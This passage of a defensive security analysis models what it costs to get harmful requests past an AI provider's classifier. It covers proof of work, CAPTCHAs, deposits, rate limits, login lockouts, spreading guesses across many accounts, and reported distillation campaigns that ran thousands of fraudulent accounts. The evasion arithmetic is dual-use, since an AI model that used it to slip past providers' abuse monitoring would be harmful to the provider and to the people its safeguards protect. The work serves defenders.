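average cost of one success = *c*/*m* + (*a*/*s*) × (1 − *m*)/*m*

When *m* is small, 1 − *m* is almost 1 and the formula shortens to:

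average cost of one success ≈ (*c* + *a*/*s*)/*m*

Take a detector with *m* = 0.5%, an attempt cost of one cent and a replacement cost of $5. The attacker needs 200 attempts on average. If flags have no consequences, he pays $2. If the provider closes an account after ten flags, each flag costs him another 50 cents and a success costs about $102. If the first flag closes the account, a success costs about $1,002. (The longer formula gives $101.50 and $997, because one of the 200 attempts isn't flagged.)

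The attack pays as long as the average gain from an attempt is larger than its average cost. If a success is worth *V*, the average gain is *m* × *V*, so the attacker breaks even at:

break-even *m* ≈ (*c* + *a*/*s*)/*V*

The table applies both formulas to a prize of $500.

| Response to flags | Cost of one success at *m* = 0.5% | Break-even *m* |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2 | 0.002% |
| Account closed after 10 flags | $102 | 0.1% |
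| Account closed at the first flag | $1,002 | 1% |

With a miss probability of *m* = 0.5%, the attack is very profitable if there are no bans, still profitable if each account is allowed ten flags, and loses money if the first flag closes the account. Making it unprofitable without bans would require a detector that misses 1/250 as many attacks. A provider that closes accounts at the first flag can tolerate a miss probability 500 times higher than one that never closes them, but this rule also harms honest users.

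Attacking a login page can cost very little when failed guesses carry no penalty. If the 100 most common passwords open about 5% of accounts, a guess from that list works about once in 2,000 tries. At an assumed hundredth of a cent per guess, an attacker pays about 20 cents for each account he opens.

### Hard targets, reusable successes and deep pockets

Both formulas use a single *m*, so their results can be misleading when some targets are harder than others. In the earlier example, *m* is 9.1% for a tenth of the targets and 0.1% for the rest, for an average of 1%. If each failed attempt costs 51 cents, an attacker who picks a new target for every attempt pays about $51 per success, which matches the result from using the average *m*. An attacker who picks a target at random and stays with it until he succeeds pays about $460 on average, or about $6 for an easy target and $510 for a hard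 one.

For a prize of $500, the hard targets aren't worth attacking. The attacker may not know in advance which ones they are, but if he stops after 50 failures, he spends at most $25.50 per target and wins about $72 on average, mostly from the easy ones. A provider that compares the average cost of a success with the prize could wrongly conclude that attacks on single targets are barely profitable.

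Reusing a successful request also lowers the average cost per success. In the competition reruns, successful attacks on Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. If an attacker pays $102 to find a request that then works half the time, each further success costs him about 52 cents, with an allowance of ten flags. Ten successes cost about $107, or less than $11 each. The value *V* should therefore include everything he can gain from one discovery, including the proceeds from selling it.

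The break-even point is irrelevant for attackers who don't care about profit. Someone who wants help with a chemical weapon, or who works for a government, may keep going until his money runs out. If accounts close at the first flag, he can make about 2,000 attempts with $10,000, which at *m* = 0.5% gives him ten successes on average. To keep his chance of even one success below 1%, the provider would need an *m* of about 0.0005%, or one in 200,000. Higher costs still help because they reduce the number of attempts he can afford.

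### Proof of work

Providers can also try to raise *c*. Much of the thinking about how to do this comes from work on spam, where the cost of sending one more message was close to zero. *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) proposed that the sender's computer should solve a puzzle for each message, an idea now known as proof of work. Solving the puzzle might take ten seconds and checking the answer a hundredth of a second. A computer that did nothing else could then send at most 8,640 messages a day. The puzzle depends on the message, the recipient and the time, so a spammer cannot reuse one answer for a million people.

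Dwork and Naor chose computing time over money because they did not want a note between friends to cost as much as a postage stamp. In their scheme, an honest user's computer spends ten seconds solving a puzzle for each message to a stranger, but the puzzle is not required for messages to people who have listed the user as a frequent correspondent. Senders of legitimate bulk mail can pay a fee to an authority that knows a shortcut for the puzzle.

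*"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (Laurie and Clayton, 2004) used the economics of spam at the time to estimate how hard the puzzle would have to be. A spammer's computer cost up to $1 a day to buy, power and connect, and he would want to earn about $1 a day on top of that. Advertisers had once paid as much as 0.1 cents per message, and Laurie and Clayton thought that price could return. At about three sales per 100,000 messages, an advertiser could afford it if each sale brought in $33, and a mortgage lead was worth $50. The spammer would then need to send 2,000 messages a day to bring in $2, so each puzzle would have to take at least 43 seconds to limit him to that number.

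But spammers were already sending mail through other people's infected computers, where they paid for neither hardware nor electricity, so proof of work could only limit how fast they sent it. Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers controlled a million of these computers. To keep spam down to 1% of the volume of legitimate mail, the puzzle would have to take 346 seconds per message, limiting each computer to 250 messages a day.

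Either puzzle would have been a heavy burden on honest users. The average computer sent about 60 messages a day, apart from mailing lists, and would have needed 43 minutes of computing for the easier puzzle and almost six hours for the harder one. Many people sent far more than the average. In one day's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, 0.62% sent more than the easier puzzle would have allowed, after an adjustment for slow computers, and 1.56% sent more than the harder one would have allowed. People also tend to switch on a computer and send their mail all at once, while a spammer's machines run day and night. When messages are counted by the hour, the puzzles would have delayed between 5% and 13% of users.

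Computers and spam prices have changed since 2004, but the objection depends on how much more spammers' machines send than honest ones. Laurie and Clayton found that the spammers' machines needed to send only four to eight times as much as the average honest one, and said a workable scheme would need a gap of many orders of magnitude. Proof of work is even weaker against attacks with a large prize. At $1 a day for a computer, a 43-second puzzle costs 0.05 cents, so solving one for each of the 200 attempts in the $500 example would add ten cents and take about two and a half hours.

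In *Proof of Work can Work*, Liu and Camp (2006) replied that the puzzle need not be equally hard for everyone. In the simpler of their two schemes, a new network address has to solve a 350-second puzzle for each of its first 14 messages. If the spam filter flags none of them, later puzzles take ten seconds. After any flag, the next 14 messages again take 350 seconds each. They assumed a filter that catches 99% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of honest mail. In their simulation, spammers needed about 349 seconds per message and honest senders about 50.

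The scheme depends far more on the false alarm rate than on the detection rate. If the filter caught only 20% of spam, a spammer would still need about 335 seconds of computing per message, because he would rarely send 14 in a row without a flag. But if it wrongly flagged 5% of honest mail, an honest sender's average would rise to about 184 seconds. A newcomer's first 14 messages also take 82 minutes of computing in total. Liu and Camp accept this because, by one security company's estimate, more than 95% of mail from unknown addresses was spam or otherwise malicious. A spammer gains nothing by moving to a new address, but he can send a few messages with little computing from a hijacked address that has a good record.

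Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, suggests requiring the puzzle only for messages that a spam filter flags as suspicious. With Liu and Camp's error rates and a 346-second puzzle, an honest sender would need about 3.5 seconds per message on average and a spammer about 343 seconds. The puzzle then works like a small penalty for each flag, and the only honest senders who have to solve it are the few whose messages the filter wrongly flags.

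### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle designed to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as picking out all the pictures with a bus. It was meant to make every attempt require some human labour, but attackers can now use AI models instead. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) lists the costs of two earlier AI solvers, per 100 puzzles, as $2.40 for one and $3 to $13 for the other. A CAPTCHA on every attempt would therefore add between 2.4 and 13 cents to *c*. The table shows how this changes the cost of one success in the example with *m* = 0.5% and $5 accounts.

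| CAPTCHA on every attempt | No bans | Ban after 10 flags | Ban at the first flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 | $102 | $1,002 |
| 2.4 cents each | $7 | $107 | $1,007 |
| 13 cents each | $28 | $128 | $1,028 |

The more expensive CAPTCHA makes a success 14 times as expensive if flags have no consequences, but adds less than 3% to the cost if the first flag closes the account. Even without bans, $28 is little to pay for a prize of $500. A CAPTCHA makes more sense where each success is worth little, as with spam comments.

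The solvers can also be slow. The one that cost $2.40 per 100 took a median of 21.8 seconds per puzzle, so a single copy could attempt about 4,000 a day. That delay would hardly matter to an attacker who needs 200 attempts, but one trying millions of passwords would have to run many copies.

If an AI service with 10 million harmless requests a day required a ten-second CAPTCHA for each one, its users would spend about 28,000 hours a day solving them. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), a test that left out the easiest formats, human participants solved 93.3% of the puzzles. At that rate, the service's users would fail about 670,000 CAPTCHAs a day. Providers can burden customers much less by asking for a CAPTCHA only when someone opens an account, but it then adds at most 13 cents to the $5 cost of replacing an account.

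### Fees and deposits

A fee raises *c* directly, and the attacker cannot avoid it by using a faster computer. But everyone else pays it too. In slides for a May 2004 talk, Laurie and Clayton calculated that one cent per email would come to $91 billion a year worldwide.

A refundable deposit puts more of the burden on the attacker. Liu and Camp mention a bond for each message as one possible form of proof of work. Suppose a customer of the AI service deposits $1 with each request and gets it back unless the classifier flags the request. At *m* = 0.5%, an attacker loses 199 deposits on average before succeeding, so the cost of a success rises from $2 to $201 even without bans. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests, an honest customer loses an average of 0.05 cents per request. A $1 fee would deter the attacker about equally well but would also take $1 from every honest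 request. With 10 million harmless requests a day, honest customers would pay $10 million a day in fees, compared with $5,000 a day in lost deposits.

The provider would have to let people appeal against wrongful flags, and each appeal would take staff time. If it kept the lost deposits, it would also earn money from false alarms and have less reason to reduce them. Some honest customers couldn't afford to have money tied up. And if an attacker pays with a stolen card, the deposit costs him little, just as a spammer who does proof of work on an infected computer uses little of his own computing power.

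### What automation does to labour costs

When people write the requests, labour can easily be the largest part of *c*. Suppose someone who earns $20 an hour needs five minutes for each attempt. The labour costs $1.67 per attempt, so at *m* = 0.5% a success costs about $333 in wages. Programs such as Gray Swan's Shade can automate this work. If a program did it for one cent per attempt, a success would cost $2.

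Automation saves much less when flags are expensive. If each flag costs the attacker a $5 account, replacing the person with the program lowers the cost of a success only from about $1,333 to $1,002, because the attacker still has to buy about 200 accounts. Cheap labour therefore does the most harm to a provider that relies on the effort of making attempts to deter attackers and does little to penalise failed attempts.

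CAPTCHAs provide some direct evidence of how quickly a labour cost can disappear. In *Open CaptchaWorld*, from May 2025, every AI agent did far worse than the human participants. The best agent, which used OpenAI's o3 model, cost $66.40 for a full sequence of puzzles. By December 2025, Wang, Zhu and colleagues had found in *COGNITION* that general-purpose AI models could reliably solve many kinds of CAPTCHA at about the cost and speed of a person. They tested seven models on 18 kinds of puzzle and used the retry formula to calculate the chance of success over several tries. Puzzles that only required recognising something were mostly easy for the models. Commercial solving services, which used to rely on human workers, have begun to combine them with AI.

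Salman and Bicakci's own solver, from September 2026, uses an openly available model and runs on the attacker's hardware, so the attacker pays no fee for each puzzle. It recognised 85.4% of the test images correctly, though this is not the share of complete puzzles it would pass. It also learns from the puzzles it is given, and could typically handle a new category of object after seeing it once or twice. The researchers simulated a year in which the CAPTCHA's operator altered the images every month to confuse the solver, and it recovered every time. The three studies suggest that an attacker who once had to pay people to solve CAPTCHAs can now do much of the work with a computer, but they measured different things, so they don't show how fast prices are falling.

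Providers can still make the puzzles harder for programs. The models in Wang and colleagues' tests did badly when they had to click on exact positions, keep objects in order or count things in a cluttered picture. When the researchers redesigned one easy puzzle to exploit these weaknesses, the best models' success rate fell from over 95% to 0%. All seven models dated from 2025, and newer ones may do better. A provider would also have to check how many of its honest users can solve the harder version.

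Many services use CAPTCHAs to protect the page where people open accounts, so cheaper CAPTCHA solving can lower the cost of replacing an account as well as the cost of an attempt. If the replacement cost *a* fell from $5 to 50 cents, each success against a service that closes accounts at the first flag would cost about $102 instead of $1,002. For a $500 prize, the break-even miss probability would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and attacking the detector with *m* = 0.5% would become profitable.

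## What rate limits cap

A high price per attempt does little to stop an attacker who has plenty of money or spends someone else's. A rate limit directly caps *n*, the number of attempts he can make, but how tight the cap is depends on what the limit counts and whether the count ever resets.

### Kinds of limit

The simplest rate limit is the *fixed window*. The service counts requests within each minute, hour or day, refuses any above the cap, and restarts the count when the next period begins. Google sets daily request quotas for its Gemini models and resets them at midnight Pacific time. A customer who uses up one day's quota just before midnight and the next day's just after can send twice the cap within a few minutes. A *rolling window*, which always covers the most recent period, prevents this. Google uses a ten-minute rolling window for its spending limits. Over a year the difference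 hardly matters, because either kind of window allows about 365 times the daily cap.

A *token bucket* holds permits and refills continuously. Each request uses up one permit, and the service refuses requests while the bucket is empty. If the bucket holds up to 100 permits and gains one every second, a customer who has been idle can send 100 requests at once and then one per second, or at most 100 + *T* requests in *T* seconds. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes this method for the company's Claude models and warns that a cap of 60 requests a minute may be enforced as one request a second, which amounts to a very small bucket.

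Login services usually count only failures. Under a *cap on consecutive failures*, each wrong password raises the count and a successful login resets it to zero. An account owner who logs in ten times a day and sometimes mistypes never comes near the cap, so this cap can be much lower than a cap on all requests.

Services respond to repeated failed logins in different ways. A *temporary lockout* blocks all logins to the account for a set time. A 15-minute lockout after every five failures allows at most 20 guesses an hour, so a temporary lockout is another form of hourly cap. A *growing delay* lengthens the wait after each failure. If the delay starts at 30 seconds and doubles up to a maximum of an hour, an owner who mistypes three times waits three and a half minutes in total. Someone guessing the password waits an hour after the eighth failure and each later one, which allows 24 guesses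 a day. A *permanent lockout* lasts until the owner proves their identity in another way or an administrator unlocks the account.

### Hourly caps and lifetime caps

A cap per period gives this bound on the attempt budget:

*n* ≤ rate × time × number of counting keys

An attacker who has ten accounts to guess at, each with a cap of 100 failures an hour, can make 24,000 guesses in a day. A window or bucket that is full at the start can add one extra allowance per key, which makes little difference over a long attack. With a lifetime cap, time drops out of the bound:

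*n* ≤ cap × number of counting keys

An attacker can get around an hourly cap on attempts by waiting. If the provider halves the cap, he needs twice as long to make the same number of attempts, but a program can easily run for months. Under a lifetime cap, waiting doesn't give him any more attempts.

Six-digit login codes show how much this matters. A single guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. The table assumes that the code changes after each guess, as codes from an app or a text message often do, and that the attacker guesses at one account as fast as the limit allows.

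| Limit on failures | Guesses in a year | Chance of success in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in total | 100 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| One an hour (a growing delay at its maximum) | 8,760 | 0.9% | 8.4% |
| Five, then a 15-minute lockout | 175,200 | 16% | 83% |
| 100 an hour | 876,000 | 58% | 99.98% |

At 100 guesses an hour, the attacker has a 50% chance of having guessed the code after about 289 days. If the code never changed and he never repeated a guess, his chance after a year would be 87.6%.

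A cap on consecutive failures falls between an hourly cap and a lifetime cap, because the owner's logins reset the count. If the owner logs in once a day, an attacker could make 99 wrong guesses every day without reaching a cap of 100. Over a year, that is about 36,000 guesses, which give a 3.5% chance of guessing a six-digit code. The cap works as a lifetime cap only on an account that the owner has stopped using. A service could limit the total by adding a second, higher cap that successful logins don't reset.

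### What the standards require

The general cap of 100 consecutive failures comes from NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025). When a service disables a password, code app or other means of authentication under this rule, the owner must register it with the account again before using it. If the failures involve two means of authentication, the service must disable both. NIST explains 100 as a compromise between the chance of a correct guess and the trouble of recovering an account. It uses a six-digit code as its example of guessing. Agencies may choose a lower cap. NIST also recommends resetting the count after a successful login, which creates the gap described above.

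NIST requires a rate limit for machine-generated codes only if they are shorter than 64 bits. A random 64-bit code has about 18 billion billion possible values, so an attacker making a billion guesses a second would need almost 300 years on average to find it.

NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a chapter of the same standard, prohibits a service from resetting the failure count when it sends someone a new login code, since an attacker could then get more guesses just by requesting another code. NIST also recommends limiting how many login requests a service sends to the owner's phone between successful logins, because some attackers trigger one request after another until the owner approves one to make them stop.

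NIST requires fingerprint and face recognition systems to impose a wait of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt after five consecutive failures, and to stop accepting attempts after 50. If the system can detect fakes such as photographs or artificial fingers, these limits rise to ten and 100. At NIST's maximum false match rate of one in 10,000, an ordinary impostor has at most a 0.5% chance of success in 50 attempts and a 1% chance in 100. These bounds hold even though the attempts are far from independent, as the same finger tends to produce the same result. A 1% chance is 100 times the chance of guessing a six-digit code in 100 attempts, but NIST allows these systems only in combination with a physical device that the owner carries.

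A cap of 100 guesses can be far too high for passwords that people choose themselves. An attacker who tries the 100 most common ones can open about one account in 20 without exceeding the cap. NIST therefore requires services to reject common passwords, and says the list should cover those an attacker is likely to try before reaching the limit. A much longer list adds little, because the limit stops the attacker before they try the extra passwords.

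Banning common passwords offers less protection against an attacker who knows the victim. *A Measurement Study of Authentication Rate-Limiting Mechanisms of Modern Websites* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier test on leaked passwords in which the guessing program had information about each user, such as their password for another site. Within 100 guesses, it found the passwords of 73% of ordinary users and 32% of security-conscious ones. NIST had written that limiting the rate of login attempts readily deals with online guessing, but removed the remark after the test appeared.

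OWASP's cap of 100 failures an hour on one account comes from version 4 of its checklist. The same item accepts many kinds of control, including temporary lockouts, growing delays, CAPTCHAs and restrictions by network address. The hourly cap alone would allow the 876,000 guesses a year in the table. According to OWASP's *Introducing the 5.0 release of the ASVS* (2025), version 5.0 requires organisations to document their security decisions, which gives them some freedom to fit the requirements to their own applications.

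A third standard, NIST's SP 800-171, covers contractors that hold sensitive US government information. Its lockout rule, reproduced in CSF Tools' *Unsuccessful Logon Attempts*, lets each organisation decide how many consecutive failures to allow within what period, and whether to respond by locking the account, delaying the next login, notifying an administrator or doing something else. A rule of this type can miss slow guessing. If five failures within 15 minutes trigger a lockout, an attacker who makes four guesses every 15 minutes never triggers it and still gets 384 a day.

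### Limits on real login pages

Lu and colleagues also measured what websites did in practice. They were able to test 182 of the 500 most popular sites in the United States, using only accounts they had created. They entered wrong passwords at fixed intervals and recorded whether each site locked the account, showed a CAPTCHA or otherwise interrupted them within 100 failures.

The researchers made one attempt every eight seconds, and 63 of the 182 sites never interrupted them. They slowed down in steps on the other 119, to as little as one attempt every 17 minutes, and 49 of those let them continue. Another 19 stopped them at every speed but failed to recognise them after they changed their network address or, in one case, deleted the browser's cookies. Altogether, 131 sites (72%) allowed 100 failures on one account. The slowest pace is 84 guesses a day, or about 31,000 a year, and the 63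 most permissive sites allowed at least 10,800 a day.

Those daily figures are extrapolations, because the tests ended shortly after 100 failures. A site with a lifetime cap of 150 would have looked the same as one with no cap. The researchers also had to leave out 104 sites that required a phone number, payment card, invitation or similar to open an account, and those sites may also have been stricter at login. A 2010 study they cite found that 126 of 150 randomly chosen sites (84%) allowed more than 100 attempts, but the two studies' samples and methods differ too much to show a trend.

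The 2018 results don't show how common weak limits are today, but new cases still appear. GCVE's *Improper Restriction of Excessive Authentication Attempts*, a page in a public database of software flaws, lists 1,075 such vulnerabilities. One of them, a missing rate limit in the product HCL Hive, dates from August 2026. The database collects reported flaws, so its total doesn't measure the share of websites that have them.

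Even a strict limit can fail if the service counts attempts by the wrong unit, such as the session instead of the account. In 2024 the security company Oasis Security found this fault in Microsoft's second login step, where a user who has entered the right password must also type a six-digit code from an app. Hason (2025) explains in *Oasis Security Research Team Discovers Microsoft Azure MFA Bypass* that Microsoft allowed ten failures per login session, but every new session had its own count and no effective limit covered the whole account. Microsoft also accepted each code for about three minutes, although most apps replace it every 30 seconds.

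The researchers calculated a 3% chance of guessing a code within those three minutes, which implies about 30,000 guesses. After 24 such periods, or about 70 minutes, their chance of success had passed 50% (the retry formula gives 52%). The true chance was higher, because the estimate ignores the newer codes that became valid during each period. At that speed, a cap of 100 failures on the whole account would have stopped them in less than a second.

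Microsoft deployed a temporary fix in July 2024, ten days after acknowledging the problem, and a permanent one in October. The details are confidential, but a much stricter limit now applies after repeated failures and lasts for about half a day. If that limit began after ten failures and blocked every further attempt, an attacker could make about 20 guesses a day, or 7,300 a year. The attacker's chance of success over a year would be about 0.7% if only one code were valid at a time.

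The account owner received no warning during the attack. Hason recommends alerting owners when someone enters a wrong code at the second step. An alert for every wrong password would produce many false alarms, but a wrong code comes from someone who already has the right password.

### Request caps on AI services

AI providers can't use limits as low as those on login pages, because a single business customer may legitimately send millions of requests a day. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish per-minute caps that rise with a customer's usage tier. The table converts some of the caps in Anthropic's documentation and in OpenAI's *Rate limits* into daily totals. Its last column gives the average number of malicious requests that would get through if a customer sent only malicious requests and the classifier missed each one with probability 0.01%.

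| Cap for one organisation | Requests per minute | Requests per day | Misses per day at *m* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lowest standard tier, Claude Opus 5 | 1,000 | 1.44 million | 144 |
| Anthropic, highest standard tier, Claude Opus 5.5 | 13,000 | 18.7 million | 1,872 |
| OpenAI, lowest paid tier, GPT-6 Astra | 5,000 | 7.2 million | 720 |
| OpenAI, highest paid tier, GPT-6 Astra | 15,000 | 21.6 million | 2,160 |

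Rate limits mainly share out computing capacity and prevent overload. They limit how fast someone can probe a classifier, but not how many times. A customer allowed 1,000 requests a minute can send 100 in six seconds, which is the maximum number of consecutive failed logins NIST allows on an account.

Providers also limit how much a customer can spend, and this usually stops an attacker much sooner. OpenAI's product page *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, where a token is a short piece of text. A request with 500 tokens of each costs three cents. Customers in the lowest paid tier can spend $500 a month, enough for about 16,700 such requests. At *m* = 0.01%, fewer than two would get through on average. The same tier is capped at one million tokens a minute, or 1,000 of these requests, so an attacker could reach the monthly spending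 limit in about 17 minutes.

OpenAI's highest standard tier has a monthly limit of $200,000, which pays for about 6.7 million of the same requests. On average, 667 of them would get through. A customer qualifies for that tier after buying $500 of credit in total. An attacker would still have to pay for the requests, unless he used a stolen card or a hijacked business account. Cheaper models allow more attempts for the same money.

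Reaching a high tier can take time as well as money. Google requires customers to spend $1,000 and wait 30 days from their first successful payment before they can enter its highest tier. Anthropic may place new organisations on lower limits until they have built up a history, which it describes as part of its protection against fraud and abuse. When a provider closes an established account, the attacker loses this history too, which raises his replacement cost *a*.

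Anthropic and OpenAI also limit how quickly a customer's usage can grow. OpenAI advises customers who have reached one million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, a customer would need about two and a half hours to reach 40 million, so such a limit delays an attack but doesn't cap its size.

Providers change their rate limits to suit demand and capacity, which can change how many attempts an attacker can make even if the classifier stays the same. An earlier version of OpenAI's product page for GPT-6 Astra listed a limit of 500 requests a minute for the lowest paid tier, and the current version lists 5,000. After a change like this, the provider may need to review a threshold it chose under the old limit, at least for attacks limited by speed rather than money.

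An AI service could also cap flags instead of requests, much as login pages cap failed attempts, but a fixed cap would treat large and small customers very differently. With a false alarm rate of 0.05%, an honest customer who sends 1,000 requests a minute receives 720 false flags a day. A lifetime cap of 100 flags would close that account in less than three and a half hours, while an honest customer who sends 100 requests a day would take about five and a half years to reach it. Login pages avoid this problem because account owners seldom fail many times in a row, however often they log in.

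### Locking out the owner

Strict limits on failed logins let attackers lock owners out of their accounts. Anyone who knows a username can enter wrong passwords until the service locks the account. OWASP's *WSTG*, a guide to testing web applications, gives three to five failures as the typical number before a lockout. If five failures lock an account for 15 minutes, keeping it locked all day would take 480 guesses. At the hundredth of a cent per guess assumed earlier for login pages, that would cost the attacker about five cents, while the owner might miss a payment deadline or lose a day's work.

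Of the 51 sites in Lu and colleagues' study that enforced a limit, 28 refused the owner's correct password once somebody else's failures had locked the account. In SP 800-171, NIST gives this danger as the reason for making most automatic lockouts temporary. But having no limit can shut people out too. The entry *Improper Control of Interaction Frequency* in MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses mentions a mail server on which attackers could block other users' access by sending many rapid requests.

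Account owners also lock themselves out. Suppose people mistype their password 5% of the time and each mistake is independent. About 1 in 8,000 people logging in would then fail three times in a row, or 1,250 out of 10 million. Ten failures in a row would practically never happen, so raising the cap from three to ten would spare almost all of these owners, but it would also give an attacker more than three times as many guesses. It would help much less with forgotten passwords, since people who have forgotten theirs may fail all ten times.

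A permanent lockout also creates work for the provider, because every locked-out owner has to go through account recovery. Attackers can then make guesses on the recovery page, for instance at the answers to security questions, and OWASP's testing guide recommends checking for a lockout there too.

NIST suggests several ways to make it harder for a stranger to lock out the owner. A service can require a CAPTCHA or similar test before each login attempt. At the solving prices given earlier, five wrong guesses would cost between 12 and 65 cents, which matters to someone who wants to lock a million accounts but not to someone with a grudge against one person. The service can also lengthen the wait as failures approach the cap. With the doubling delay described above, an attacker would need almost four days to reach 100 failures, though the owner may still face an hour's wait in the meantime.

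A third option is to check whether an attempt fits the owner's habits, such as the usual network address, location and browser. If the service counts failures separately for devices on which the owner has logged in before, a stranger's failures lock only unfamiliar devices. The owner can still log in unless he has a new phone or is travelling.

Companies that build products on an AI model may send all their users' requests to the provider through one account. If the provider closes accounts after a certain number of flags, one malicious user could get the whole product cut off. OpenAI advises these companies to set usage limits for each user, and to consider a hard cap or a manual review for anyone who exceeds them.

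## Whose attempts are counted

When a company sends all its users' requests through one account, the provider counts them as a single user. Attackers try to use several accounts, because each one has its own allowance of attempts. A per-account limit therefore only protects the service if extra accounts are hard to get, or if the provider has *linkage*, the ability to tell that requests from different accounts come from one actor.

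### What each counting key covers

On a login page, a per-account limit caps the attempts against each target, because the account belongs to the victim. On an AI service, the account belongs to the attacker, so the limit restricts only one of the attacker's identities. The table compares the main keys for counting attempts.

| Counting key | What a limit stops | What it leaves open | Honest users it can hurt |
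|---|---|---|---|
| Target, such as a login account or card number | Many guesses at one victim, wherever they come from | A few guesses at each of many victims | Owners whom a stranger locks out |
| Customer account | Many attempts by one customer | Attempts spread over many accounts | Companies whose users share one account |
| Network address | Many attempts through one connection | Attackers with many addresses | People behind a shared address |
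| Device | Many attempts from one phone or browser | Attackers who change or reset devices | People who use a shared computer |
| Payment card | Many accounts paid for with one card | Stolen cards and disposable card numbers | Families and firms that share a card, and people without one |

Suppose 2,000 students and staff each log in once a day through a university's single network address and mistype their passwords 5% of the time, producing about 100 failures a day. A daily cap of ten failures per address would shut them all out after about 200 logins, but an attacker with 10,000 addresses could still make 100,000 guesses a day.

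AI services have fewer ways to group attempts for counting. All customers send their requests to the same model, so counting by target would put everyone in one total. The provider has to count by some identifier of the sender, and an attacker can often get more than one.

### Guessing in depth and in breadth

An attacker can guess in depth, making many guesses at one account, or in breadth, making a few guesses at each of many accounts. He needs depth to get into a particular person's account. If any account will do, breadth works at least as well and is much harder to stop.

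The 100 most common passwords open about 5% of accounts. An attacker who can make a million guesses could attack in depth, trying all 100 passwords on each of 10,000 accounts. He would get into about 500 and reach a cap of 100 failures on the rest. If he instead attacked in breadth, trying only the most common password once on each of a million accounts, he would get into more than 500, because that password is more popular than the average one on the list, and no account would record more than one failure. Lowering the cap from 100 to three would severely restrict the attack in depth but not affect the attack in breadth.

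The same applies to six-digit codes, if the code alone is enough to log in. A cap of 100 failures limits the chance of getting into any one account to 0.01%, but one guess at each of a million accounts gives a 63% chance of getting into at least one.

A limit per address does restrict guessing across many accounts. With a cap of ten failures a day per address, an attacker needs 100,000 addresses to make a million guesses in one day, or 10,000 to make them in ten days. The service can also watch its total number of failures, without grouping them by any key such as account or address. If it receives 10 million honest login attempts a day and people mistype 5% of them, a million extra failures would triple the daily total from 500,000 to 1.5 million. The service would know that an attack was under way, but not which failures were part of it.

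### Card details and 389 separate counts

Online card payments show what happens when each company counts only the attempts made on its own site. Many shops ask for the three-digit security code on the back of the card, and this code has at most 1,000 possible values. In *Does The Online Card Payment Landscape Unwittingly Facilitate Fraud?*, Ali, Arief and colleagues (2017) used their own cards to examine the payment pages of 389 of the most visited websites.

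| Tries allowed at a card's details | Websites |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 27 |
| 6 to 10 | 276 |
| 11 to 50 | 33 |
| No limit | 6 |
| Bank authenticates the customer (3D Secure) | 47 |

Ten guesses at a three-digit security code have only a 1% chance of success, so the typical limit looks adequate for a single shop, but an attacker can spread guesses across many shops. Of the sites that allowed six to ten tries, 238 checked the security code. At six tries each, they would together allow 1,428 guesses at one card, more than enough to cover every code. The researchers found the codes of all their Visa test cards and made more than 11,000 guesses without meeting a central limit. Because shops also differed in which details they checked, an attacker would need at most 1,060 guesses instead of 60,000.

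Mastercard's network detected the same kind of guessing after fewer than ten attempts, even when the researchers spread them over several websites. At that point, an attacker has less than a 1% chance of having found the code. Ali and colleagues take this as evidence that a globally integrated card network can add up attempts across websites. They did not know whether Visa could have changed its network to do the same, and their results describe both networks as they were at the time.

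3D Secure also brings the attempts together, because the bank that issued the card sees every payment request for it. But only 12% of the sites used it. According to 2014 figures that the researchers cite, up to 43% of customers in the United States and 55% in China abandoned the purchase at the 3D Secure login screen. A shop that adopts the system loses those sales, while an attacker can move to shops without it.

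Before publishing, the researchers notified 36 of the affected websites. Four weeks later, 28 had changed nothing. Of the other eight, one had capped tries at 100 per card number in 24 hours, and three now had caps of five or ten per network address. Two had added delays. The other two had started checking the customer's address, which gave attackers another detail to test. None of these changes could stop guesses spread over hundreds of shops.

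### What another account costs

Many services ask new users for a phone number and send it a code, so that each account requires access to a phone. Vendors will receive the code for a customer for a small fee. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, from December 2025, presents an index of these fees for more than 500 platforms. The averages below cover the year to July 2025.

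| Country of the phone number | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| Japan | $4.93 |

The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. Prices also vary by platform, from a worldwide average of $0.08 for Meta to $1.02 for WhatsApp. Some of the cheap verifications don't work. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another. The difference was largely due to whether the numbers came from virtual or physical SIMs. If a buyer has to pay for failures, a $0.26 verification costs $1.24 per working account at the lower success rate and $0.29 at the higher one.

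These prices cover only the phone check, and an AI service may also require a payment method. If the phone check were the only obstacle, replacing an account would cost 26 cents at the US price. In the earlier example with bans at the first flag, a success would then cost about $54 instead of $1,002.

### Networks of thousands of accounts

Attackers already use this many accounts against AI services. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes three AI companies that collected answers from its Claude models to train their own models. According to Anthropic, they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. In one case, a service that resold access to Claude ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. Verifying 24,000 phone numbers would cost about $6,200 at the average US price and $118,000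 at the average Japanese price.

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported larger campaigns. The biggest, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 850 per account, far below the 1.44 million a day that Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows for Claude Opus 5. In another campaign, Moonshot AI allegedly passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 accounts. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day, so no request cap that honest customers could tolerate would have stopped the campaign.

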